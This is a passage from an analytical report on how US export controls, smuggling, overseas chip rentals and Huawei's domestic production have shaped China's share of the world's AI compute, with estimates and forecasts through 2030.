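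Security features that can withstand a determined attacker would take longer. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only their development, and Ansari cites a further four years for them to spread widely. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives a later estimate, with fully tamper-proof hardware in wide use between about 2032 and 2038 even with enough money and help from chipmakers. It suggests starting with seals that show signs of tampering, which owners could add to existing servers, with occasional inspections. These could be in wide use between about 2029 and 2034. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated long enough for governments to wait for the strongest features.

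## How quickly did export controls change China's share of AI compute?

China's experience since October 2022 is the closest thing to a test of the argument. Its legal purchases fell from about 15% of the computing power Nvidia sold to about 2% within roughly two years, but smuggling and overseas rentals made up much of the loss. As the argument implies, the share of AI compute available to Chinese companies that came from chips predating the first rule had shrunk to only about 2% by the end of 2025. Nearly all the rest came from newer chips, which Chinese companies rented abroad, bought from domestic makers, smuggled in or imported legally within the limits.

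### What Chinese companies could buy under each rule

The October 2022 rule banned exports to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The rule applied only to chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia could comply by slowing only the links. The resulting A800 and H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100.

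An October 2023 update restricted both chips and set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. The purchase figures in the table come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies largely on Epoch AI's sales data.

| Period | US rule | Main chips still on legal sale to China | Estimated legal purchases (H100-equivalents) |
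|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | No general limit on AI chips | A100 | 63,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Limits on arithmetic speed and links | A800, H800 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | Stricter limits on arithmetic speed | H20, AMD's MI308X | 245,000 |
| April to July 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | None of comparable importance | Very few |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20 allowed again | H20, but China restricted imports | Very few |
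| From January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for better chips | H200, AMD's MI325X | Orders unconfirmed in April 2026 |
| From November 2026 | Licence also needed for large overseas rentals | As before | Too early to estimate |

About 86% of the foreign computing power that China bought legally by the end of 2025 arrived after the first export control rule, in chips designed to meet the limits in force at the time.

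Under the January 2026 policy, American exporters must show that sales to China do not come at the expense of American customers, and Chinese buyers must set up procedures to comply with the export rules, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report. The chips must also be available for independent testing in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so three million of them would also exceed all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025.

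None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping the practice in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it. The Commerce Department issued a rule on these rentals on November 19. Overseas data centers now need a licence to rent a Chinese company more than about 750 H100-equivalents, according to the Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026). Existing providers have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop. The rule also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries but exempts some recommendation systems for shopping and social media.

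The limit of 750 H100-equivalents is low, since one megawatt of server power can run about that many H100s. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate deals to replace a million rented H100-equivalents with rentals just under the limit.

According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the same rule adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

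### How fast did China's share of Nvidia's chips fall?

Nvidia's sales are the best evidence of the rules' effect because they cover a long period and Nvidia supplied most of China's legal imports. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold roughly 13 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of the 20 million sold worldwide. The growth in its cumulative sales implies that it had sold about 650,000 by the end of 2022 and 1.7 million by the end of 2023. Nvidia therefore sold a little over 1 million in 2023 and between 11 and 12 million over the next two years.

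China's A800 and H800 purchases equaled about 15% of one year's sales at the 2023 level. Its H20 purchases were about 2% of sales in 2024 and 2025, or 6% to 8% with smuggled chips included.

China's share of all the Nvidia computing power ever sold fell more slowly, as expected of a stock. Legal purchases made up about 13% of the total at the end of 2023 and 3% (7% to 8% including smuggled chips) at the end of 2025. These figures are rough, especially for 2023, but the share clearly fell. The October 2023 update had a large effect within two years, while the original rule had done little to reduce the computing speed China could buy.

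The H20 makes the change in China's share of AI compute look larger than it was for some purposes. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which ChinaTalk describes as arguably better than the H100 for serving a model to users.

### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%, mostly because they differ in what they include.

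| Estimate | Date it applies to | China's share | Smuggled chips | Rented chips | Domestic chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 2025 | About 15% | Unclear | Probably not | Probably |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | Just over 5% | No | No | Huawei only |
| Epoch AI, owners plus its smuggling estimate | End of 2025 | About 9% | Yes | No | Huawei only |
| ChinaTalk, without rentals | End of 2025 | About 9% | Yes | No | Yes |
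| ChinaTalk, full estimate | End of 2025 | About 14% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | 2022 to 2026 | About 10% | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2026 | About 9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The figure of just over 5% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which found that China's share had fallen over time. It corresponds to 1.12 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips brings China's total to 1.78 million. The world total already includes the smuggled chips.

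ChinaTalk reached almost the same total for compute inside China, 1.82 million, with a different mix. It counted about 200,000 fewer smuggled H100-equivalents than Epoch AI but added about 200,000 from smaller Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon. Its full breakdown was:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
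| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

Rentals are the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk added up known clusters, such as those Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* instead estimates that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. It puts the holdings of major American cloud companies at about 16 million of the world's 20 million. The upper limit is implausible because it leaves almost nothing for the clouds' other customers, but it shows how little anyone outside these companies knows.

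A second ChinaTalk article also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing China's AI industry needs to train and run its models. ChinaTalk admits that this method involved more guesswork, so the agreement adds only a little confidence.

Official Chinese figures provide another check on the estimates of compute inside the country. A reader of the first ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to both estimates. But *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives an official figure for June 2025 equal to only about 790,000 H100s. China's stock is unlikely to have doubled in six months, so the two official figures probably use different definitions.

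Tao also cites the earlier Epoch AI estimate of 15% for China and 70% for the United States, which probably came from its database of large clusters. That database covers only part of the world's compute, so the drop from 15% to 5% reflects the change of method more than the effect of export controls.

Epoch AI's work on imports uses customs records to establish where chips ended up, so its 10% figure may include some smuggled chips that Chinese customs recorded on arrival. That would explain why the figure is closer to 9% than to 5%.

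### The forecast for 2027

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies would have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. According to 정, about 24% of that was rented abroad and 22% was smuggled. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) also puts the combined share at almost half.

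If the world's stock reaches about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, China's share will be around 9%, down from the 14% ChinaTalk estimated for a year earlier. The two estimates use different methods, but both count rentals and smuggling. If both are right, China's compute will grow about 1.6-fold in 2026 while the world's grows 2.5-fold.

IFP expected China's total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027 if earlier trends continued. ServerNews reports that about 65% of this would be American-designed chips. The forecast predates the rule on rentals and shows why the rule could matter more than the current share of rented chips suggests.

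| | End of 2026 | End of 2027, without the rule | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million | 1.8 million | 43% |
| All other compute | 3.6 million | 6.0 million | 2.4 million | 57% |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million | 4.2 million | 100% |

Rented chips make up less than a quarter of China's stock but 43% of its expected growth. IFP expected rentals to grow 2.8-fold in 2027 and the rest of China's compute to grow 1.7-fold, so only rentals would keep up with the rest of the world. If global sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock would also grow about 2.5-fold, to roughly 125 million.

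Even without the new rule, China's share would fall to about 7% by the end of 2027. If the rule froze rentals at 1.0 million H100-equivalents, China would have 7.0 million, or 5.6% of the world total. If it ended rentals, China would have 6.0 million, or just under 5%. Both calculations assume that Chinese companies do not replace the lost rentals by smuggling more chips or buying more domestic ones.

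Some rentals will probably continue. The Commerce Department can grant licenses, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

Rhodium Group found that a broader crackdown, in which the United States enforced the rental rule, stopped most smuggling and withdrew H200 licences, would double America's lead over China in compute in 2027, from six times as much to twelve. Ending rentals alone would cut IFP's forecast of China's compute by about a third, which would widen the lead by half.

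### How long do the rules take to work?

Fixing gaps in the rules has been the slowest step. Washington took a year to restrict the A800 and H800 and another 18 months to restrict the H20. It restricted rentals just over four years after the first rule. Each gap let China buy or rent new chips, while the chips it had from before the controls mattered less and less.

The market reacted within days of the November 2026 rule taking effect. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centers were trying to sell their capacity to American customers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks had paused related loans. The day after the rule took effect, DAMAC, an Emirati company that had supplied Nvidia computing to Alibaba,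 cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia.

This speed reflects the difference between owning chips and renting them. A Chinese company keeps the chips it bought before a sales ban, so its share of compute falls only as others add more. A rental ban can take away chips the company is already using, which directly reduces China's usable stock even though the chips stay where they are and are rented to other customers.

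Renters also cannot stockpile computing power, whereas companies that expect a sales ban can order chips early and use them for a while after it begins. Chinese companies bought about two and a half times as much computing power in the year the A800 and H800 were on sale as they had in A100s over the previous two years. Some of that may have been stockpiling, but demand for AI chips was also rising quickly everywhere, so the totals don't show how much of the increase came from each.

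A stockpile does not last long when needs grow quickly. Suppose a company's purchases would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, and it buys an extra year's worth at the current level before a ban. The extra chips would cover its growth for only about six months. Under the rental rule, a company can at most bring forward some work, such as a large training run, before the February deadline.

Building up enforcement takes longer than writing rules. The United States had eight export control officers abroad in 2025. According to 정, it plans to have 20 by the end of 2026, and 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress provides the money.

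### What would China have had without the controls?

Nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without controls, but its actual purchases suggest rough possibilities. The table applies three assumptions to ChinaTalk's estimate of compute inside China at the end of 2025. It leaves out rented compute, which Chinese companies would have needed less if they could have imported the same chips.

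| Assumption | H100-equivalents in China | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Chinese companies spent their H20 money on H100s | 2.1 million | About 10% |
| Chinese companies kept buying a seventh of Nvidia's output | 2.8 million | 14% |
| Chinese companies bought an H100 in place of every H20 | 3.1 million | About 15% |

The first alternative uses Epoch AI's figure of almost $18 billion for China's H20 purchases. At $34,000 each, that money would have bought about 530,000 H100s, with more than twice the total computing speed of the H20s. This assumption is cautious, because companies that could buy better chips might well have spent more. The last alternative is generous, because it would have cost Chinese companies about $51 billion.

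The middle assumption is that China would have kept the share it took in 2023, when the rules barely limited computing speed, with ordinary purchases replacing the H20s and the smuggled chips. On this assumption, the controls had reduced the compute inside China by about a third by the end of 2025. Chinese companies might not have kept their 2023 share, however, because American companies were increasing their spending very quickly and chips were in short supply.

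All three alternatives keep domestic production at its actual level. If the controls encouraged Chinese companies to make and buy more domestic chips, the real effect of the controls was smaller than estimated.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese developers were short of compute well before the November rule. In May 2026, Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reported that shortages were holding back Chinese AI companies. It cited an estimate that OpenAI had about as much compute as all of them combined.

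In November, according to 정, Z.AI was having trouble developing GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expected that if it lost its overseas compute, the time between its major models would grow from six months to a year or more, because Chinese chips could not meet its needs.

These are weak evidence of the rule's effect. The news about Z.AI came only eight days after the rule took effect and nearly three months before existing providers had to comply. Data centers may have dropped Chinese customers early, but a model due in November could easily have been late for other reasons. Moonshot's estimate is a forecast, and the company has an interest in persuading both governments that it needs more chips.

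Moonshot's forecast helps settle a disagreement about what Chinese companies can use rented chips for. ChinaTalk thought they probably could not use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that distance was no obstacle to training and that China's limits on exporting user data were a bigger problem. If losing rentals would double the time Moonshot needs to produce a model, the reader was probably right about distance.

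ServerNews reports that IFP put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones in October 2026. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. He blamed both the chip rules and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, often larger, model.

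### Did the controls fail, or speed up China's own chip industry?

IFP estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much training compute as China, yet Chinese developers' models were only months behind. Critics can argue that if such a large advantage in compute produces such a small lead, cutting China's share further may not achieve much.

IFP argues that distillation lets Chinese developers benefit from American compute without having access to it. When an American company improves its model, its Chinese competitors can distill a better model from it. The restrictions have also led Chinese developers to work harder on efficiency, according to a Brookings Institution commentary cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Both explanations suggest that a country's share of compute is a poor measure of how good its best model is. It is a better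 guide to how many copies of a model the country can run and how many experiments its researchers can try.

Critics also argue that controls push China to become self-sufficient. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that tighter rules speed this up and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American technology. He said in 2025 that China was "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, agreed that Chinese hardware was improving but found that major bottlenecks remained.

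There is some evidence that China substituted domestic chips for Nvidia's. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of computing power during 2025, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused. The Council on Foreign Relations, however, sees Huawei's position as proof that controls work, because the company still makes far less than Nvidia. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand even at peak production, so American chips would add to China's compute rather than replace domestic chips.

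China's decisions also weaken Huang's case. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports. A government that turns away chips during a shortage is likely to pursue self-sufficiency whether or not the United States sells to it.

How much the controls reduced China's total compute depends heavily on how much of its domestic chip production they caused. If Chinese companies had kept buying a seventh of Nvidia's output but had no domestic chips, China would have had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost exactly what it had. So if the controls were responsible for every AI chip that China made, they did not reduce its total compute. That is an extreme assumption, since the United States had already restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and Huawei would have made some AI chips anyway. Chinese chips may also perform worse than their rated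 speeds suggest.

Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 allow a similar comparison. They show how many times as much compute the United States would have as China:

| US policy | China fails to expand chip production much | China expands successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Sell China access through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the United States a bigger lead whether Chinese production succeeds or fails. But if strict controls caused China to succeed, we should compare the top left and bottom right cells of the table, and the lead would be fivefold under either policy.

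## Could rising Chinese chip output reverse the conclusion?

Rising Chinese chip output could reverse the conclusion, and fast turnover would make the reversal quick. When most of the stock is recent chips, the producers of those chips account for most of the stock, whether or not a control covers them. Suppose producers outside the control account for 4% of both new chips and the stock, and their share of production then jumps to 20% and stays there. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, their share of it reaches 13.6% after one year and 17.4% after two. If it grows 1.3-fold a year, their share reaches only 10.5% after two years, because older, mostly controlled chips still make up more of the stock.

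Everything therefore depends on whether Chinese output can grow faster than output elsewhere. In 2026 it grew more slowly.

### How many AI chips does China make?

In the most detailed estimate, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, and Nvidia's at 4.5 million and 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider, because Nvidia's average chip is between six and seven times as fast. Huawei's 2026 chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that share is no higher than 6%.

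Huawei's output was larger relative to Nvidia's in 2025. Most of Huawei's chips that year were Ascend 910Cs, each worth about 0.8 of an H100, so it probably produced 500,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia sold about 8 million. In 2026, Huawei's computing output grew about 1.6-fold and Nvidia's nearly tripled.

The best figures for China's other designers are shipments inside China in the first half of 2026, from the market research firm IDC. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips and that Huawei shipped 572,000, which was 28% of the market. Alibaba's T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Together, these four shipped about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei, which is roughly 760,000 a year at that pace. If each chip equals a quarter to a half of an H100, they add 190,000 to 380,000 H100-equivalents, bringing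 China's total output for 2026 to between 1.1 and 1.3 million.

Forecasts of Huawei's output have varied widely.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all of China) | 200,000 | | |
| SemiAnalysis, as cited by the Council on Foreign Relations | 200,000 to 300,000 | | |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 (910C only) | About 300,000 | 600,000 | |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
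| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

The Bloomberg figures come from Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Much of the disagreement is about memory. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce 1.5 million logic dies in 2025 but would lack the memory to turn most of them into chips. Epoch AI's later estimate gives more weight to stockpiled and smuggled memory, and half of its 2026 total is a new model, the 950PR, that doesn't use high-bandwidth memory.

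Epoch AI's figure for 2025 matches an assumption that the Council on Foreign Relations had called aggressive, which was twice the highest public estimate. That gives sceptics of Chinese production some reason for caution. But even under that assumption, the Council projected that Huawei's computing output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving much faster. In the median case, it fell to 1%.

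### What holds Chinese production back?

The lack of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines limits the quality of Chinese chips more than the number of logic dies China can make. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip foundry, uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. If all of that capacity went to Ascend chips, SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year.

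Those dies would be slow, however. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030. CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, judges that China has built parts of EUV lithography prototypes but that they are probably far from reliable tools. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the Chinese analyst Xiang Ligang also named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

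Yield, the fraction of dies that work, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an Epoch AI example, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would at the same defect density. This helps explain why Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres where the 910C had two of about 665. At that defect density, the change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. Because a wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, it would produce about 3.3 times as many working ones. The trade-off is speed, since a 950 has only half the performance of an H100.

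SMIC is also slow. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate of eight months from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes.

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Chinese chip output. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it in 2026 as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei. CXMT, the largest of these makers, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to this memory at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 100,000 a month in 2028. If CXMT reaches that level, Nvidia's advantage would shrink to 11 times.

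The increase in Chinese chip output may already be behind schedule. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese memory will go into about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026, but Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making the type these chips need in volume. Without those chips, Huawei's computing output for the year would be about 14% lower.

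Prices also point to a severe shortage. Huawei raised the price of its 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar as the 950DT at the $20,000 price Epoch AI had assumed, and more than six times as much at the new price.

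Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory, according to a report by The Information summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). The report describes a smuggler whose company designs nearly worthless processors. Packaging firms outside mainland China attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, which gets the memory past export controls because the US rules for a package depend on its processor. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory, though many pieces crack or warp. A Shenzhen broker said the price of one unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, but its account of the shortage fits the price rises.

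China's chip output has relied on stockpiled foreign parts, so it overstates how much China can make alone. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before US restrictions took effect, and TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies before the authorities found out. Epoch AI estimates that chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory provide about 380,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and it expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, only slightly more than now and about 1% of Nvidia's output.

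Smuggling more memory would help Huawei only to a limited extent. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese makers supply. This would cost over $40 billion and bring Huawei to about 11% of Nvidia's output. Huawei could also make more chips like the 950PR, whose memory is easier to obtain but has only half the bandwidth of the 910C's. The 950PR is better suited to processing prompts than to generating replies.

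China is strong in chip packaging, and much of the equipment for it is not export-controlled. Huawei needs this strength because it plans to quadruple the speed of its chips by 2028, while SMIC's next process will add only about 20% to transistor density. Most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei also plans to stack one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but not in Ascend chips until 2030. Both dies in a stack have to work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from phone chips would work, but only around 1% of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies.

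Software reduces the useful output further. Huawei's CANN programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance, less than the 80% its rated speed implies.

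Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, but Tom's Hardware puts its power draw at nearly four times that of comparable Nvidia systems. Software is the easiest of these limits for China to overcome, because improving it doesn't require restricted equipment.

AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's next training chip, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) says this is three quarters earlier than planned, and that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand.

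### When would Chinese output matter worldwide?

Let D be the yearly output of Chinese producers and F the yearly output of producers under the control, both in H100-equivalents. If D grows by a factor d each year and F by a factor f, then after T years:

D ÷ F = (starting ratio) × (d ÷ f)^T

Chinese producers make 20% of all chips when D is a quarter of F. Setting the ratio to 0.25 and solving for T gives:

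T = ln(0.25 ÷ starting ratio) ÷ ln(d ÷ f)

With a starting ratio of 3%, the wait is about 12 years if d = 3 and f = 2.5. It is about 5 years if d = 2 and f = 1.3, even though Chinese output grows more slowly, because only the ratio of the two growth rates matters. If Chinese output doubled each year while controlled output grew 2.5-fold each year, the Chinese ratio would fall by a fifth annually.

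Estimates of Huawei's and Nvidia's output can replace these illustrative numbers. Leaving out the other designers changes the ratio between F and D little. Nvidia makes about two-thirds of the controlled total, so including the other controlled designers multiplies F by about 1.5, and including the other Chinese designers multiplies D by up to about the same amount.

| Case | Starting ratio | d | f | Time until a 20% share |
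|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from 2025 to 2026 continues | 3.8% in 2026 | About 1.6 | 2.8 | Never |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory only, trend from 2026 to 2028 | 1% in 2028 | 2.9 | 2.1 | About 10 years |
| The same, measured by memory bandwidth | 3.2% in 2028 | 3.1 | 2.0 | About 5 years |
| Optimistic Chinese expansion, Nvidia's output flat after 2028 | 3.8% in 2026 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.4 | 5 to 7 years |
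| Optimistic Chinese expansion, Nvidia's growth continues | 3.8% in 2026 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 2.1 | Never, or about a century |

The last two cases use Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is 12% to 18% of the roughly 100 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. But if Nvidia's output kept growing 2.1-fold a year until 2030, Huawei's output would be only 3% to 4% of Nvidia's, about the same as today.

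The crossover also depends on the unit used. In the cases that use only Chinese memory, it moves from about 2038 to 2033 if chips are counted by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed, because Huawei's chips have more bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed than Nvidia's will in 2028. All these dates come from extrapolating short trends a long way. A new bottleneck in packaging or logic could delay the crossover, and a working Chinese EUV machine could bring it forward.

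Rhodium Group's projections provide a separate check. In its scenario of strict controls and successful Chinese expansion, America's lead falls from twelvefold in 2027 to fivefold in 2030, which means China's compute grows by about 34% a year relative to America's. If that pace continued, China would reach a fifth of the two countries' combined compute during 2031. If the expansion failed, there would be no crossover.

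The stock follows production with a delay. If both kinds of output have grown steadily for years, the ratio of the two stocks is:

(D ÷ F) × (d ÷ (d − 1)) ÷ (f ÷ (f − 1))

With d = 3 and f = 2.5, the stock ratio is 90% of the production ratio and lags it by about seven months. With d = 2 and f = 1.3, it is 46% of the production ratio and lags it by 1.8 years. Slow growth elsewhere thus makes production cross over much sooner, but gives the controlling states more time before the stock does too.

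If China made 20% of the world's new AI compute, those controlling the rest of production would still have most of the world's compute. If the ratio of Chinese to controlled output then rose by 40% a year, China would take about four years to go from 20% to half of production.

### Control over China's compute and over the world's

Within China, the controlling states have already lost much of their hold on new supply. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese designers passed half of the domestic market in 2026. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected their share to reach 90%.

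These percentages are a poor measure of Chinese strength, because domestic designers gain market share whenever imports fall. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Nvidia announced a complete halt to sales in China on November 17. If smuggling stopped as well, Chinese designers would soon have the whole market without making any more chips than before.

How much this loss matters depends on the purpose of the control. If the aim is to keep China's total compute small, domestic chips matter only for the computing power they add, which is still modest compared with the 2.8 million H100-equivalents available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. If the aim is to track chips or build in security features, the control misses every domestic chip. A system that tracked every Nvidia chip in the world could still miss most new chips in China, and only an agreement with Beijing could close that gap.

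Control over the world's compute would weaken much later, but exports could spread uncontrolled chips to more countries. Huawei has looked at markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Exporting a Huawei chip gives a foreign buyer an alternative to accepting American conditions, but it does not change the uncontrolled share of the world's stock, because the chip was already outside the control.

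For now, that alternative is small. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, foreign buyers would get 88,000 H100-equivalents, about the computing power of the 35,000 GB300s that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates alone in 2025. Each exported chip would also leave one fewer for Chinese customers, who already cannot get enough. As of December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations had found no evidence of a large AI data center outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated.

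### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Like Jensen Huang, American Affairs argues that the controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency. It rejects the common claim that China "has always aggressively pursued self-reliance," arguing that the semiconductor industry was different from other sectors. In its view, competition over AI and the need to replace American chips now drive Chinese companies to adopt domestic chipmaking tools they might otherwise have ignored.

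The market figures fit this view. Nvidia had 90% of China's AI compute before the controls, according to Epoch AI, and 34% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Part of that fall is the direct effect of banning sales, so the growth in Chinese volumes is better evidence. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later, and nine of the 11 Chinese designers that IDC tracks shipped more than before. Still, AI chip sales were growing quickly almost everywhere, so some of this growth would have happened under free trade.

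Beijing's restriction of H20 imports in 2025 supports the opposing view, and its later conduct has been similar. Parekh cites reporting that China has been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy domestic chips, and Tom's Hardware describes pressure on Chinese suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand. The Council on Foreign Relations explains the H20 restrictions differently, saying that China refused weaker chips to bargain for better ones. IFP also considers this possible, and warns that selling more powerful chips in response would give China what it wanted while eroding America's main advantage.

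Much of the dispute comes from treating the controls as a single policy. Restrictions on finished chips send Chinese customers to Huawei, giving it revenue and a reason to expand, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment make expansion harder. In 2026 Huawei had more customers than it could supply, so extra demand mainly raised prices. The push towards self-sufficiency will matter more once new memory plants open. It may already matter for software, because Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to find and fix the faults in Huawei's tools.

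CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI rather than semiconductors, so they should be judged by whether they widen the gap in compute. By that standard, controls can speed up China's chip industry and still succeed, as long as they deny China more computing power than they cause it to produce.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario for sales of Nvidia's H200, China would import 3 million of the chips in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, or 7.5 million H100-equivalents in total. If those sales were blocked, Huawei would need until early 2029 to make up the loss, even if its output doubled every year, as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, and even if it would have made no AI chips from 2026 onwards had the sales gone ahead. On those assumptions, China would then have more compute with the sales blocked than with them allowed, unless they would have continued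 beyond 2027.

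## What happens to the argument if AI compute growth slows?

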